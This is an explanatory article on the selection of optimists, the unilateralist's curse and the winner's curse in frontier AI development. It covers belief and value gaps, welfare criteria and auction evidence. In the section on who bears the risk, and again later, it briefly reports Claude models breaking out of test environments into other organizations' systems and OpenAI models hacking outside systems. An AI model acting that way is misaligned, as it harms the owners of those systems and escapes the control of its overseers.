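# Selection of optimists and the unilateralist's curse in frontier AI development

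## Who decides to build frontier AI, and who bears the risk

The selection of optimists is the tendency for an activity to be taken up by the people who think it safest or most rewarding. In frontier AI, the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, the worry is that the few companies involved are the ones that most underestimate the danger. The unilateralist's curse is a related problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead on its own estimate. The one with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead, and everyone bears the consequences. Neither problem requires greed or indifference, since the head of an AI company could care about the rest of humanity as much as anyone should and still run a risk that the rest of humanity would refuse if it knew the facts.

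### The developers and what they can decide alone

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains frontier models. In late 2026, the American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact, on September 29, as did the chipmaker Nvidia (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Microsoft is a borderline case. The Commerce Department has agreements to test powerful models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Chinese companies build competing models under a different government, and RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, warned that American limits on releases could hand them a victory.

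The relevant choices for a developer are whether to train a more capable model, whether to deploy it, and whether to release its weights. Deploying a model means letting staff or customers use it while it stays on the company's computers. Releasing the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, lets anyone download, run and alter it. A company can switch off a model it has deployed, but it can't recall weights that others have already copied.

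Formally, an American developer still makes all three choices itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, sets up a voluntary framework. If a model passes a threshold of hacking ability, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order also states that nothing in that part of it authorizes mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute anyway.

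State law requires more, but mostly documentation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and lets government bodies check their claims. The September accord adds internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

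In practice the government has put much more pressure on developers than that. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls part of an emerging system of "de facto licensing". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, describes the Fable action as a ban on foreign users. Later that month, according to RANE, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration. By July officials were deciding which companies got early access to certain models, according to two anonymous sources cited in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), though the White House called participation voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models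 remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown.

In late 2026, developers do not decide entirely alone, because an American company can no longer assume that it may release a strong model when and to whom it likes. But the known government interventions all concern access to existing models, and were prompted by the danger of hacking. Nothing published gives officials a say over whether a company trains a more capable model, and the pressure on releases depends on the discretion of whoever holds office.

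Roughly everyone is exposed to the consequences of frontier AI development. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. An investor who reads that warning can decline to invest, but someone who has never used a chatbot gets no warning and has no offer to decline. People have already been exposed in this way on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, Mascellino wrote, and the owners of those systems had not volunteered for the test. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, imposes a duty of reasonable care toward everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. That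 duty lets victims sue after they are harmed, but it gives them no say beforehand in whether the risk is taken.

### Risk, externalities and the two optima

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or damage on a similar scale. Most of that damage would be an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI development to also produce large benefits that developers can't charge for, and they worry that heavy liability would prevent some of those benefits.

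The private optimum is the choice that is best for the decider, while the social optimum is the choice that is best when everyone's gains and losses count. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose releasing a model brings its developer a gain of 10 and everyone else a gain of 20. If a catastrophe follows, the developer loses 100, which is all it has, and everyone else loses 9,900. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe.

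- The developer comes out ahead if 10 is more than 100*p*, so for any risk below 10%.
- Everyone together comes out ahead if 30 is more than 10,000*p*, so only for a risk below 0.3%.

If the risk is really 1%, a selfish developer expects to gain 10 − 1 = 9, so it releases the AI. The expected result for the world as a whole is 30 − 100, a loss of 70. This difference between the developer's stakes and everyone's combined stakes is a value gap.

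A developer that counts every gain and loss in the world as its own will release only if it thinks the risk is below 0.3%. If it thinks the risk is 0.1%, it calculates that the world gains 30 − 10 = 20, and it releases. The expected loss is the same 70 as before, but here it comes from a belief gap, the difference between the developer's estimate of the risk and the estimate society would act on.

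Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what a value gap could do on a larger scale. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains from arriving early and bears only part of the danger its speed adds. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The inputs come from a worked scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real risk. Even the slower course isn't the social optimum, because the joint payoff leaves out what customers gain and what everyone outside the companies stands to lose.

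Developers have to estimate *p*, although the discussion so far has treated it as known. Each estimate is the true value plus some error. Because the event can happen at most once and leaves no track record to count, "true value" can be taken to mean the probability that a clear-headed person with all the available evidence would give. An estimator is unbiased if its errors average out to zero, but its individual estimates still vary. If the true value is 1%, five equally altruistic developers might estimate 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.4% and 2%. Their average is exactly right, and four of them hold back, but the one at 0.1% releases the model, so the outcome is the same as if all five had been that optimistic.

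### Three claims that can come apart

The argument about AI developers usually arrives as a single complaint, that reckless optimists are gambling with everyone's lives. It contains three claims:

1. The people who build frontier AI are more optimistic about its safety than other people are.
2. The most optimistic among the builders determines what happens.
3. The resulting risk is greater than a well-informed society would accept.

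Each can hold without the others. The five saints above are on average no more optimistic than anyone else, yet one of them decides for all, and the risk is too high. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this situation, with unbiased errors and actors who all want the common good.

Developers might also be optimistic as a group without the most optimistic one determining what gets built. If a new model needed consent from a regulator or from most rival developers, one company's optimism would not be enough for it to go ahead. If the pace of development depends mainly on who owns the most chips, the leader might be the richest company and only as optimistic as the average developer.

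Companies can take excessive risks without being optimistic. In Gan's model, they agree about the danger but race because the prize for arriving first is large and others would bear much of the damage.

Even if builders are unusually optimistic and the most optimistic one sets the pace, society might be right to be content with the result. The optimists may be correct, or the benefits to everyone else may be so large that a well-informed public would accept more risk than the developers are taking. A survey in which AI company staff worried less than outsiders would therefore support the claim that builders are unusually optimistic, but it would not show whether the most optimistic one sets the pace or whether society should be content with the result.

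The oldest of these ideas is the winner's curse, which comes from auction theory and says that the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, extends this reasoning from bidders who want a bargain to actors who want what is best for everyone. It opens with the examples of a dangerous virus, a surprise party and a country that decides by itself to cool the planet. The journal version followed in 2016.

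Van der Merwe and colleagues brought the idea to AI law in 2024. Liability deters a company only to the extent that it expects to cause harm, so they feared "winner's curse-like dynamics" in which the keenest developers are those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". The economics of AI racing has different origins. Gan builds on models of patent races from the 1970s and 1980s and on a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues about how the value of being first can weaken safety incentives. That literature is useful for understanding the value gap, but Gan's model, at least, doesn't include differences of opinion about the danger.

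### Where the optimism could come from

If staff at frontier developers rate the risk lower than outside experts do, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for very different responses.

One way an AI company can fill up with optimists is selection, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People who think AI is likely to kill them mostly don't apply for jobs building it, while people who think it is safe do. Selection can affect who founds a company, which founders investors back, who joins and who quits.

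Working at a developer may also make people more optimistic than they were when they arrived, an example of what medical researchers call a treatment effect. Their colleagues are relaxed about the risks. Their savings are in company shares, and they have already told their families that the job is a good idea, which could encourage motivated reasoning, or coming to believe what suits one's interests or earlier choices. The job could also make people less optimistic, since an engineer who watches a model break out of its test environment may become more worried.

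The explanation most favorable to developers is that insiders have seen the models, test results and safeguards, and may worry less because there is less to worry about. This explanation has some merit. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to lag well behind the companies in information and technical competence, and Ziosi cites the companies' expertise as a reason for California to let them design their own precautions.

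But a company's leaders don't always act on what its staff know. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu summarizes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a written record of a danger can help people who later sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could discourage developers from investigating their own models. Even developers who know a great deal about how a model behaves this year may not know how likely its successors are to cause a catastrophe.

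In principle, the explanations make different predictions. If selection is at work, new recruits are already more optimistic than their peers on their first day. Treatment and knowledge both predict that people grow more optimistic after they join. Showing outsiders the same evidence without giving them the job could separate those two. If the outsiders also become more optimistic, the insiders' optimism probably came from what they knew; if they read it all and stay worried, the job itself is the more likely cause. All three can operate at once in a real company, even in the same employee.

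The cause of the belief gap matters for policy because it determines whose risk estimate needs correcting. If selection or motivated reasoning produced the gap, the developer's estimate is too low and someone else's should replace it. If insiders do know better, society's estimate is wrong, and a rule forcing developers to act on it would block models worth releasing.

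## Accepting risk because of beliefs or because of values

A developer deciding whether to build an AI model in effect compares its estimate of the catastrophic risk with its break-even risk, the level at which expected losses equal expected gains. If the developer would gain *g* from success and lose *l* from failure, its expected net gain at risk *p* is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*. This is zero when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *l*), and the developer builds if its estimate of the risk is below that level.

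A belief gap makes that estimate too low, while a value gap makes the break-even risk too high.

### One project, three developers

Suppose society gains 100 if a project goes well and loses 1,000 if it fails. Society breaks even when the risk of failure is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. If society estimates the risk at 15%, it expects 85 − 150 = −65 and would not build. These numbers are invented, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rivalry between states, also uses 15% as the chance that AI far more capable than people ends in catastrophe. It takes that figure from expert surveys.

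Developer A bears every gain and loss, as a perfect altruist would, but estimates the risk at 5%. Its expected value is 95 − 50 = 45, so it builds. A has the same break-even risk as society, but if it always estimates risks at a third of society's figure, it will accept any risk that society estimates at below about 27%.

Developer B agrees that the risk is 15%, but it keeps 30 of the gain and bears only 10 of the loss. It would therefore build at any risk up to 30/40, or 75%. At 15% it expects a net gain of 25.5 − 1.5 = 24.

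A real company could easily have both problems. Developer C, for example, has A's estimate and B's stakes, and expects 28 from building. The table shows what each developer expects from building, both now and after a change in its beliefs or its stakes.

| Developer | Now | If it comes to believe 15% | If it bears every gain and loss | If both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low estimate, full stakes | +45 | −65 | +45 | −65 |
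| B: society's estimate, small stakes | +24 | +24 | −65 | −65 |
| C: low estimate, small stakes | +28 | +24 | +45 | −65 |

C would still build if only one of the two problems were corrected. Convincing C of the danger lowers its expected gain by only 4, because it would bear just 10 of the 1,000 in losses and so has little reason to care whether the risk is 5% or 15%. Making C count everyone's gains and losses as its own raises its expected gain, because it now includes benefits to other people that it previously ignored and still thinks the danger is small.

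*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds the same two gaps in a formal model of a company choosing how widely to release an algorithm. The company weighs only its own share of the expected harm, and it uses its own, lower estimate of that harm. The difference in beliefs still matters after a tax makes the company pay for all the harm.

### Telling the gaps apart

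All three developers build, so an observer who sees only what they build can't tell whether a difference in beliefs or in values explains the decision. Duffie (2014) explains in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* that this problem is general, because a difference in beliefs leads to the same choices as shared beliefs combined with different valuations of the outcomes. For example, a developer that accepts the 15% figure but counts each unit of loss as a third of a unit and each unit of gain as about 1.12 units would expect 45 from the project, as A does. It would agree with A about the project whatever sums were at stake.

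Two experiments based on the table would distinguish A from B. The first is to give both developers good evidence that the risk is 15%. A would stop building, because its threshold is 9.1%. B would continue, because it already believes the risk is 15% and would stop only if convinced that it was above 75%. The second is to internalise costs fully, so that each developer bears every loss it causes. This would stop B but wouldn't change A's decision to build.

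Nobody can run those experiments cleanly on a real company, but researchers can instead study the choices people make with their own money, where the employer's incentives don't apply. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, did this for mid-level managers in securitised finance, the business of packaging loans into investments. If the managers had known in 2004–2006 that a housing crash was coming and sold the packages anyway, they should have been careful with their own homes. But the average manager neither timed the market nor bought cautiously, and some groups were especially aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng suggested asking whether the bankers got caught up in the hype.

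That is decent evidence for a belief gap, at least among middle managers. A similar test would be hard to run for AI, because a banker who expects a housing crash can sell their house and rent, but an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone has no equivalent trade. Buying shares in one's own AI company shows confidence that the company will make money, which is compatible with almost any view of the technology's safety.

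Another substitute is to examine people's arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into individual premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were settled. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 25.7% concerned forecasts, 19.0% concerned current facts, and 11.1% concerned values. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

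So the public argument about extinction is mostly about beliefs, which evidence could in principle change. This doesn't show that developers build because of their beliefs. A company in B's position has good reason to talk about how safe its product is, and little reason to announce that it keeps 30 and bears 10. Koçak and colleagues accept that what speakers say may not match their private reasoning. Their method recovers unstated premises, including many about values, but only those that the stated argument depends on.

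### Cases that strain the distinction

A developer whose owners would die in the catastrophe can still have a value gap, because it counts their deaths and nobody else's. Suppose that B's owners would die, which raises its loss from 10 to 100. Its break-even risk falls from 75% to 30/130, or 23%, which is still more than twice society's 9.1%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for two competitors racing to build human-level AI. Each counts its own ruin but not the other's, so the total loss is double what either one considers, and both deploy too early.

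Competition can remove even the restraint that comes from fear of one's own death. In Tan's model, a competitor that holds back still dies if its rival's AI goes wrong. Because the danger is the same whether it moves first or second, only the prize for being first affects its choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

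This result depends heavily on the rival being certain to race. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice before a race has begun and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. The more basic point doesn't require a race. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

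An altruist who builds despite a high risk estimate is harder to classify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In the invented example, that whole range is above society's break-even risk. An altruist with such an estimate may build because they expect someone worse to do so otherwise. If a rival would run the project at a 25% risk, the expected value to the world is 75 − 250 = −175. An altruist who could run it at 15% would raise that value by 110, to −65. The altruist's decision then depends on a belief about the rival, so better evidence about the rival could change it.

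The altruist might also agree with society about every fact but disagree about what counts as a loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will age and die without superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He doesn't claim that this is the right moral view all things considered, and in the LessWrong discussion of the paper he offered it as one possible component of a fuller view.

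Suppose an altruist who accepts Bostrom's premise values the loss at 300 instead of 1,000, because future generations no longer count. The break-even risk rises to 25%, and at 15% the altruist expects a gain of 40. This is strictly speaking a moral disagreement rather than a value gap, because the altruist doesn't stand to gain more or lose less than anyone else. But the altruist behaves just like the selfish B in the two experiments. Confirming the 15% figure would not change the altruist's decision, while a bill for the full 1,000 would stop the project.

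Motivated reasoning causes a different difficulty. A developer may sincerely put the risk at 5% because it owns a lot of shares in the project, so its belief gap exists only because of its private stakes. Evidence should change its decision, which rests on a belief, but it has a motive to explain the evidence away. Making it bear the full loss may not help either, because it thinks the loss is unlikely.

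Having more to lose may not make people look harder at the danger. The bankers had their own houses at stake and still didn't see the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong suggest in *Distorted beliefs and financial sector* that wishful thinking may have spread through the industry as prices rose, leading to groupthink and collective wilful blindness. If something similar happens at an AI company, neither remedy may work on its managers while the boom lasts.

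Finally, a developer can agree with society about the risk and disagree about the benefits. At a 15% risk, the project breaks even if success is worth about 176 to the world instead of 100. A developer who expects AI to cure most diseases might well put the value at 1,000, which raises the break-even risk to 50%. To the extent that this disagreement is factual, such as about whether the cures will arrive, it works like a belief gap, and evidence could settle it. Comparing people's probabilities of doom won't reveal this disagreement, since two people could give the same probability and still make opposite decisions.

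### Whose beliefs should measure welfare

The analysis so far has treated society as having a single estimate of 15%. In reality, people disagree, often honestly, and the verdict on developer A depends entirely on whose estimate is used. A destroys 65 units of value by the 15% estimate but adds 45 by its own.

The simplest answer is to use the beliefs of the planner, an imagined regulator acting for society. Guerreiro and colleagues do this, following earlier work in economics. They treat the differences between developers and society as honest disagreement, and assume developers are never more pessimistic than society. Under those assumptions, an optimistic developer releases too much almost by definition. This approach has some merit because a regulator has to act on some estimate, and can hardly act on one it thinks is wrong. But someone who thinks the regulator is wrong has no reason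 to accept the result.

A planner might instead try to combine everyone's beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, begin with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both think so, which means at least one must be wrong. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society shouldn't approve the duel merely because both men prefer it, since their agreement comes from contradictory beliefs. They would have society follow unanimous preferences only where people also agree on the probabilities. From this they prove that society's probability must be a weighted average of individual ones.

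In the example, giving equal weight to 5% and 15% produces 10%, and building loses 10. Giving A's estimate a weight of 60% produces 9%, and building gains 1. The decision therefore depends on the weights, which the theorem doesn't specify. If every person on Earth gets the same weight, the developers' views have almost no effect, whereas weighting by expertise might let them dominate. Averaging can also discard information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the rule can commit society to a choice that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information.

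Economists have also looked for ways to judge a decision without deciding whose beliefs are right. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, give the example of Joe and Bob, who bet $100 on what is inside a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure that it isn't. They can only find out by cutting the pillow open, and the winner will pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $35, so both want the bet. But the bet only moves $100 from one to the other and destroys a $50 pillow, so together they end up $50 poorer whoever is right.

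Under the belief-neutral criterion, one outcome is worse than another if total welfare is lower under every reasonable belief. In the basic version, the reasonable beliefs are those of the people involved and every weighted average of those beliefs.

By this criterion, B's project is worse than doing nothing, because everyone in B's story, including B, puts the risk at 15%, and building loses 65 at that risk. In A's story, beliefs range from 5% to 15%. Building is better than doing nothing below the break-even risk of 9.1% and worse above it, so the criterion cannot rank the two options. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a version of the pillow bet with the same problem, in which Bob thinks that the pillow is poisonous and that destroying it would protect the public.

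When there is no verdict, they recommend leaving the market alone, which for A would mean letting it build. This default is much more attractive for bets between traders than for AI, because Joe and Bob both agreed to risk the pillow, while most of the people who would bear A's losses haven't agreed to any risk. It also isn't obvious that leaving A alone is neutral when its project could change the world for everyone.

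The criterion could still be useful if the range of reasonable beliefs were narrower. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow a planner to exclude beliefs it knows to be wrong. If even the most optimistic credible estimate were 10%, building would be worse than not building under every remaining belief, and nobody would have to decide which belief was right.

Economists normally approve of a trade if everyone involved prefers it. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more cautious test, which also requires that some single belief exist under which everyone would prefer the trade, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. A's project already fails the usual test, since the people who put the risk at 15% don't want it. A ban fails it too, since A doesn't want that. The new test works for trades that people can decline, but the paper points out that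 a country has to decide some things, such as whether to use nuclear power, for everyone at once.

Some economists think the state should not judge people's beliefs. Duffie sees no good reason to treat a difference in beliefs more harshly than a difference in appetite for risk when two consenting adults want to trade. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* shows that if a regulator of such trades must meet three mild-sounding consistency conditions, laissez-faire is the only possible policy. Neither objection does much to defend developer A's position. Duffie explicitly sets aside harm to third parties while calling it clearly relevant to policy, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on third parties.

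The more serious objection to stopping A is that A may be right about the risk. If the risk is 5%, the world loses 45 when a planner refuses permission, and some people will die of diseases the project would have cured. Developers who have inside evidence of safety should share what they can, and society's estimate of the risk should fall if the evidence is good. The hard question is how to handle any disagreement that remains.

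However, people who are less optimistic could also be right. Gilboa and colleagues observe that if each person might be wrong, everyone might be, so the truth could lie outside the range of opinions. In the example, building would have an expected value of 89 if the true risk were 1%, and −340 if it were 40%. The true risk could exceed 15% by much more than it could fall below 5%. Waiting also allows building later if A turns out to be right, though the delay would harm people such as Bostrom's patients.

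A planner choosing only between the two estimates should refuse if it thinks there is more than about a 41% chance that the 15% figure is right. To conclude that, it needs some reason beyond the fact that people disagree with A to think the optimist is the one who is mistaken. One possible reason is that developers with more pessimistic estimates would not have started the project.

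## The winner's curse: why the highest estimate is usually too high

The idea that an optimist who acts is probably mistaken comes from the study of auctions. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much that is. The right to drill for offshore oil is the standard example, since the oil sells for the same price whoever pumps it. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, as when someone buys a painting purely to look at it. Most real auctions have elements of both, according to Kagel and Levin's *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (2001).

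### The offshore oil leases

The American government sells offshore drilling leases by sealed bid. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining won virtually everything it bid on at one sale in the Gulf of Mexico, and was then short of money for a couple of years. Ed Capen, a researcher there, told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that managers asked the research department how to avoid a repeat. The researchers first tried taking about 30% off the bids, but the geologists had already lowered their estimates of the odds of finding oil and the geophysicists had lowered their estimates of the targets' size, so the company bought nothing.

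Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell published a better method in 1971, in the paper that introduced the term "winner's curse". A company's experts may be right on average across all the tracts they assess, but the company mostly wins the ones they overrated. Capen advised bidding only about 30% of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, repeats the engineers' finding that the companies' highest serious bid on a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest. In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million, so the winners could have won the same tracts for roughly $530 million less.

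Whether the industry lost money is less clear. Thaler describes two analyses of the Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found an average loss of $192,128 per lease across 1,223 leases, 62% of which were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate and different oil prices and found a profit, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less, including Texaco, which should have bid about 15% of what it did.

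Some economists also suspected that the engineers had a commercial motive, because a company that persuades its rivals to bid less pays less for its oil. The suspicion had some basis, since Capen recalled that the head of research at Atlantic saw publication as "legalized collusion".

### How far the highest estimate overshoots

Suppose *N* bidders estimate the value of an item whose true value is *v*. Bidder *i*'s estimate is *v* + *σe*ᵢ, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and each *e*ᵢ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased. The highest one is *v* + *σM*, where *M* is the largest of the *N* draws, so it exceeds the true value by an average of *σ* times the mean of *M*.

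The larger of two bidders' errors equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. That average has an expected value of zero, so the expected larger error is half the expected distance. If the errors are independent standard normal draws, their difference is normal with a standard deviation of √2, and its expected size is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. The larger error is therefore about 0.56 on average.

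With more bidders, the largest draw is below *x* only if all *N* draws are. The probability of that is Φ(*x*)ᴺ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw is below *x*. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and its mean is

E[*M*] = ∫ *x* · *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the normal density and the integral covers all values of *x*. The table gives the results, along with the results for errors that are partly shared.

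| Bidders | Average overshoot, independent errors | Average overshoot, correlation 0.5 | Chance that the highest estimate is too high, independent errors | Same chance, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 0.40*σ* | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85*σ* | 0.60*σ* | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16*σ* | 0.82*σ* | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* | 1.09*σ* | 99.9% | 91% |
| 30 | 2.04*σ* | 1.44*σ* | almost 100% | 97% |

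The first few rivals matter most. Going from two bidders to five adds more to the overshoot than going from ten to thirty.

Errors are partly shared when, for example, every oil company relies on the same mistaken theory of where oil collects. We can model this by splitting each error into two parts, *e*ᵢ = √*ρ* · *c* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *u*ᵢ, where *c* is common to everyone, *u*ᵢ is the bidder's own and *ρ* is the correlation between any two bidders' errors. The common part moves all the estimates together, so who comes out highest depends only on the individual part, which has a smaller standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5 and five bidders, the overshoot is 0.71 × 1.16, or about 0.82.

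The shared error doesn't go away, however. It averages zero over many auctions, but in any single auction it is typically about 0.71*σ* in either direction, and comparing the estimates can't reveal it because they all contain it. It could even make the highest estimate too low. With independent errors, all five bidders underestimate the value only one time in 32, but with a correlation of 0.5 they all do so one time in six.

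For AI risk, the most optimistic estimate is the lowest one. Suppose the true risk is 1% and estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest of five independent estimates will typically be about 0.28%. This is just low enough for the altruistic developer in the earlier example, who would release a model only if the risk were below 0.3%, to release it. If the errors in the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest estimate is typically about 0.41%, and the developer does not release the model.

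Developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and test similar models, so their errors are probably far from independent. That makes the winner's curse weaker among them than the simplest calculation suggests. It also means that agreement among developers is weak evidence that they are right.

### Bid shading

Bidders can protect themselves by shading, which means bidding less than their estimate. How much less they should bid depends on what the estimate would imply about the item's value if it were the highest.

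Kagel and Levin's laboratory auctions make this easy to calculate. Each of *n* bidders receives a private estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within *ε* of the item's true value, *v*. On average, the highest of the *n* estimates lies *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up the range from *v* − *ε* to *v* + *ε*, which is *ε*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) above the true value. A bidder with estimate *x* should therefore subtract that amount to estimate the item's value. If *x* is $100 and *ε* is $12, the item is worth $92.80 on average to someone who wins against three rivals, and $91 to someone who wins against six.

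A winner who bid exactly that much would only break even on average, so it makes sense to bid lower still. In the Nash equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only their own strategy, everyone bids close to *x* − *ε*, or $88 in this example.

Fully rational bidders escape the curse because they lower their bids to allow for the winning estimate being too high on average. Thaler distinguishes winners who lose money from winners who profit less than they expected, and lowering bids by the right amount prevents both outcomes. A developer could treat its risk estimate in the same way by conditioning on being decisive, which means assuming that everyone else able to build the model has judged it not worth building.

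Companies may find it harder than individuals do to shade their bids. Kagel and Levin's survey includes an account that one of them heard from a geologist at a major oil company. When the bidding department began cutting bids so far that the company won very few auctions, the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates.

### What bidders do in the laboratory

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first experiment to demonstrate the curse. They had 419 MBA students in 12 classes bid on jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8, and the students bid in groups of 4 to 26. They underestimated the value on average, with a mean estimate of $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. A few very high bids raised that average considerably. Nobody learned the results until the end, so the experiment shows only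 that beginners are vulnerable. But the students hardly adjusted their bids for conditions that make the curse worse. The number of rivals had no significant effect on individual bids, and each extra dollar of uncertainty lowered a bid by only three cents.

Thaler describes a takeover puzzle, devised by the same researchers, that requires similar reasoning from a single buyer. A company is worth anywhere from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely. It is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owners know the value, and they accept any offer that at least matches it. Most people offer between $50 and $75, because a share is worth $75 to them on average. But the owners accept $60 only if a share is worth $60 or less to them, which means $30 on average, or $45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average. Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll gave 69 MBA students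 20 rounds of this with real money and feedback, and only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

Kagel and Levin gave bidders more help. Their subjects started with a cash balance and, after every auction, saw all the bids, all the private estimates and the true value. Beginners still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. In 82% of auctions, the high bid was above the break-even level, and 40% of the subjects went bankrupt.

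Experience helped somewhat. Subjects who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment made $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, against an equilibrium profit of $7.48. In groups of six or seven they lost $0.54, because they bid more aggressively against more rivals when they needed to shade their bids more. Subjects with at least two earlier sessions largely stopped losing money, but they still bid too much and earned well below the equilibrium profit. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel et al., 1989) attributes part of the improvement to selection rather than learning, because the worst overbidders went bankrupt.

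Hansen and Lott objected that the subjects may have been gambling sensibly, since they could not lose more than their starting balance. If so, the experiments would be evidence about incentives rather than beliefs. But when Lind and Plott made subjects work off their debts by photocopying and running errands, the results were much the same. Kagel and Levin also found that almost all their subjects had enough cash at stake to make overbidding a mistake.

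Publishing a pessimistic estimate can reduce the winner's curse. When Kagel and Levin announced the lowest private estimate to groups of six or seven bidders, the seller's revenue fell by $1.79 per auction, although equilibrium theory predicted a rise. They attribute the fall to the most optimistic bidders revising their estimates downward.

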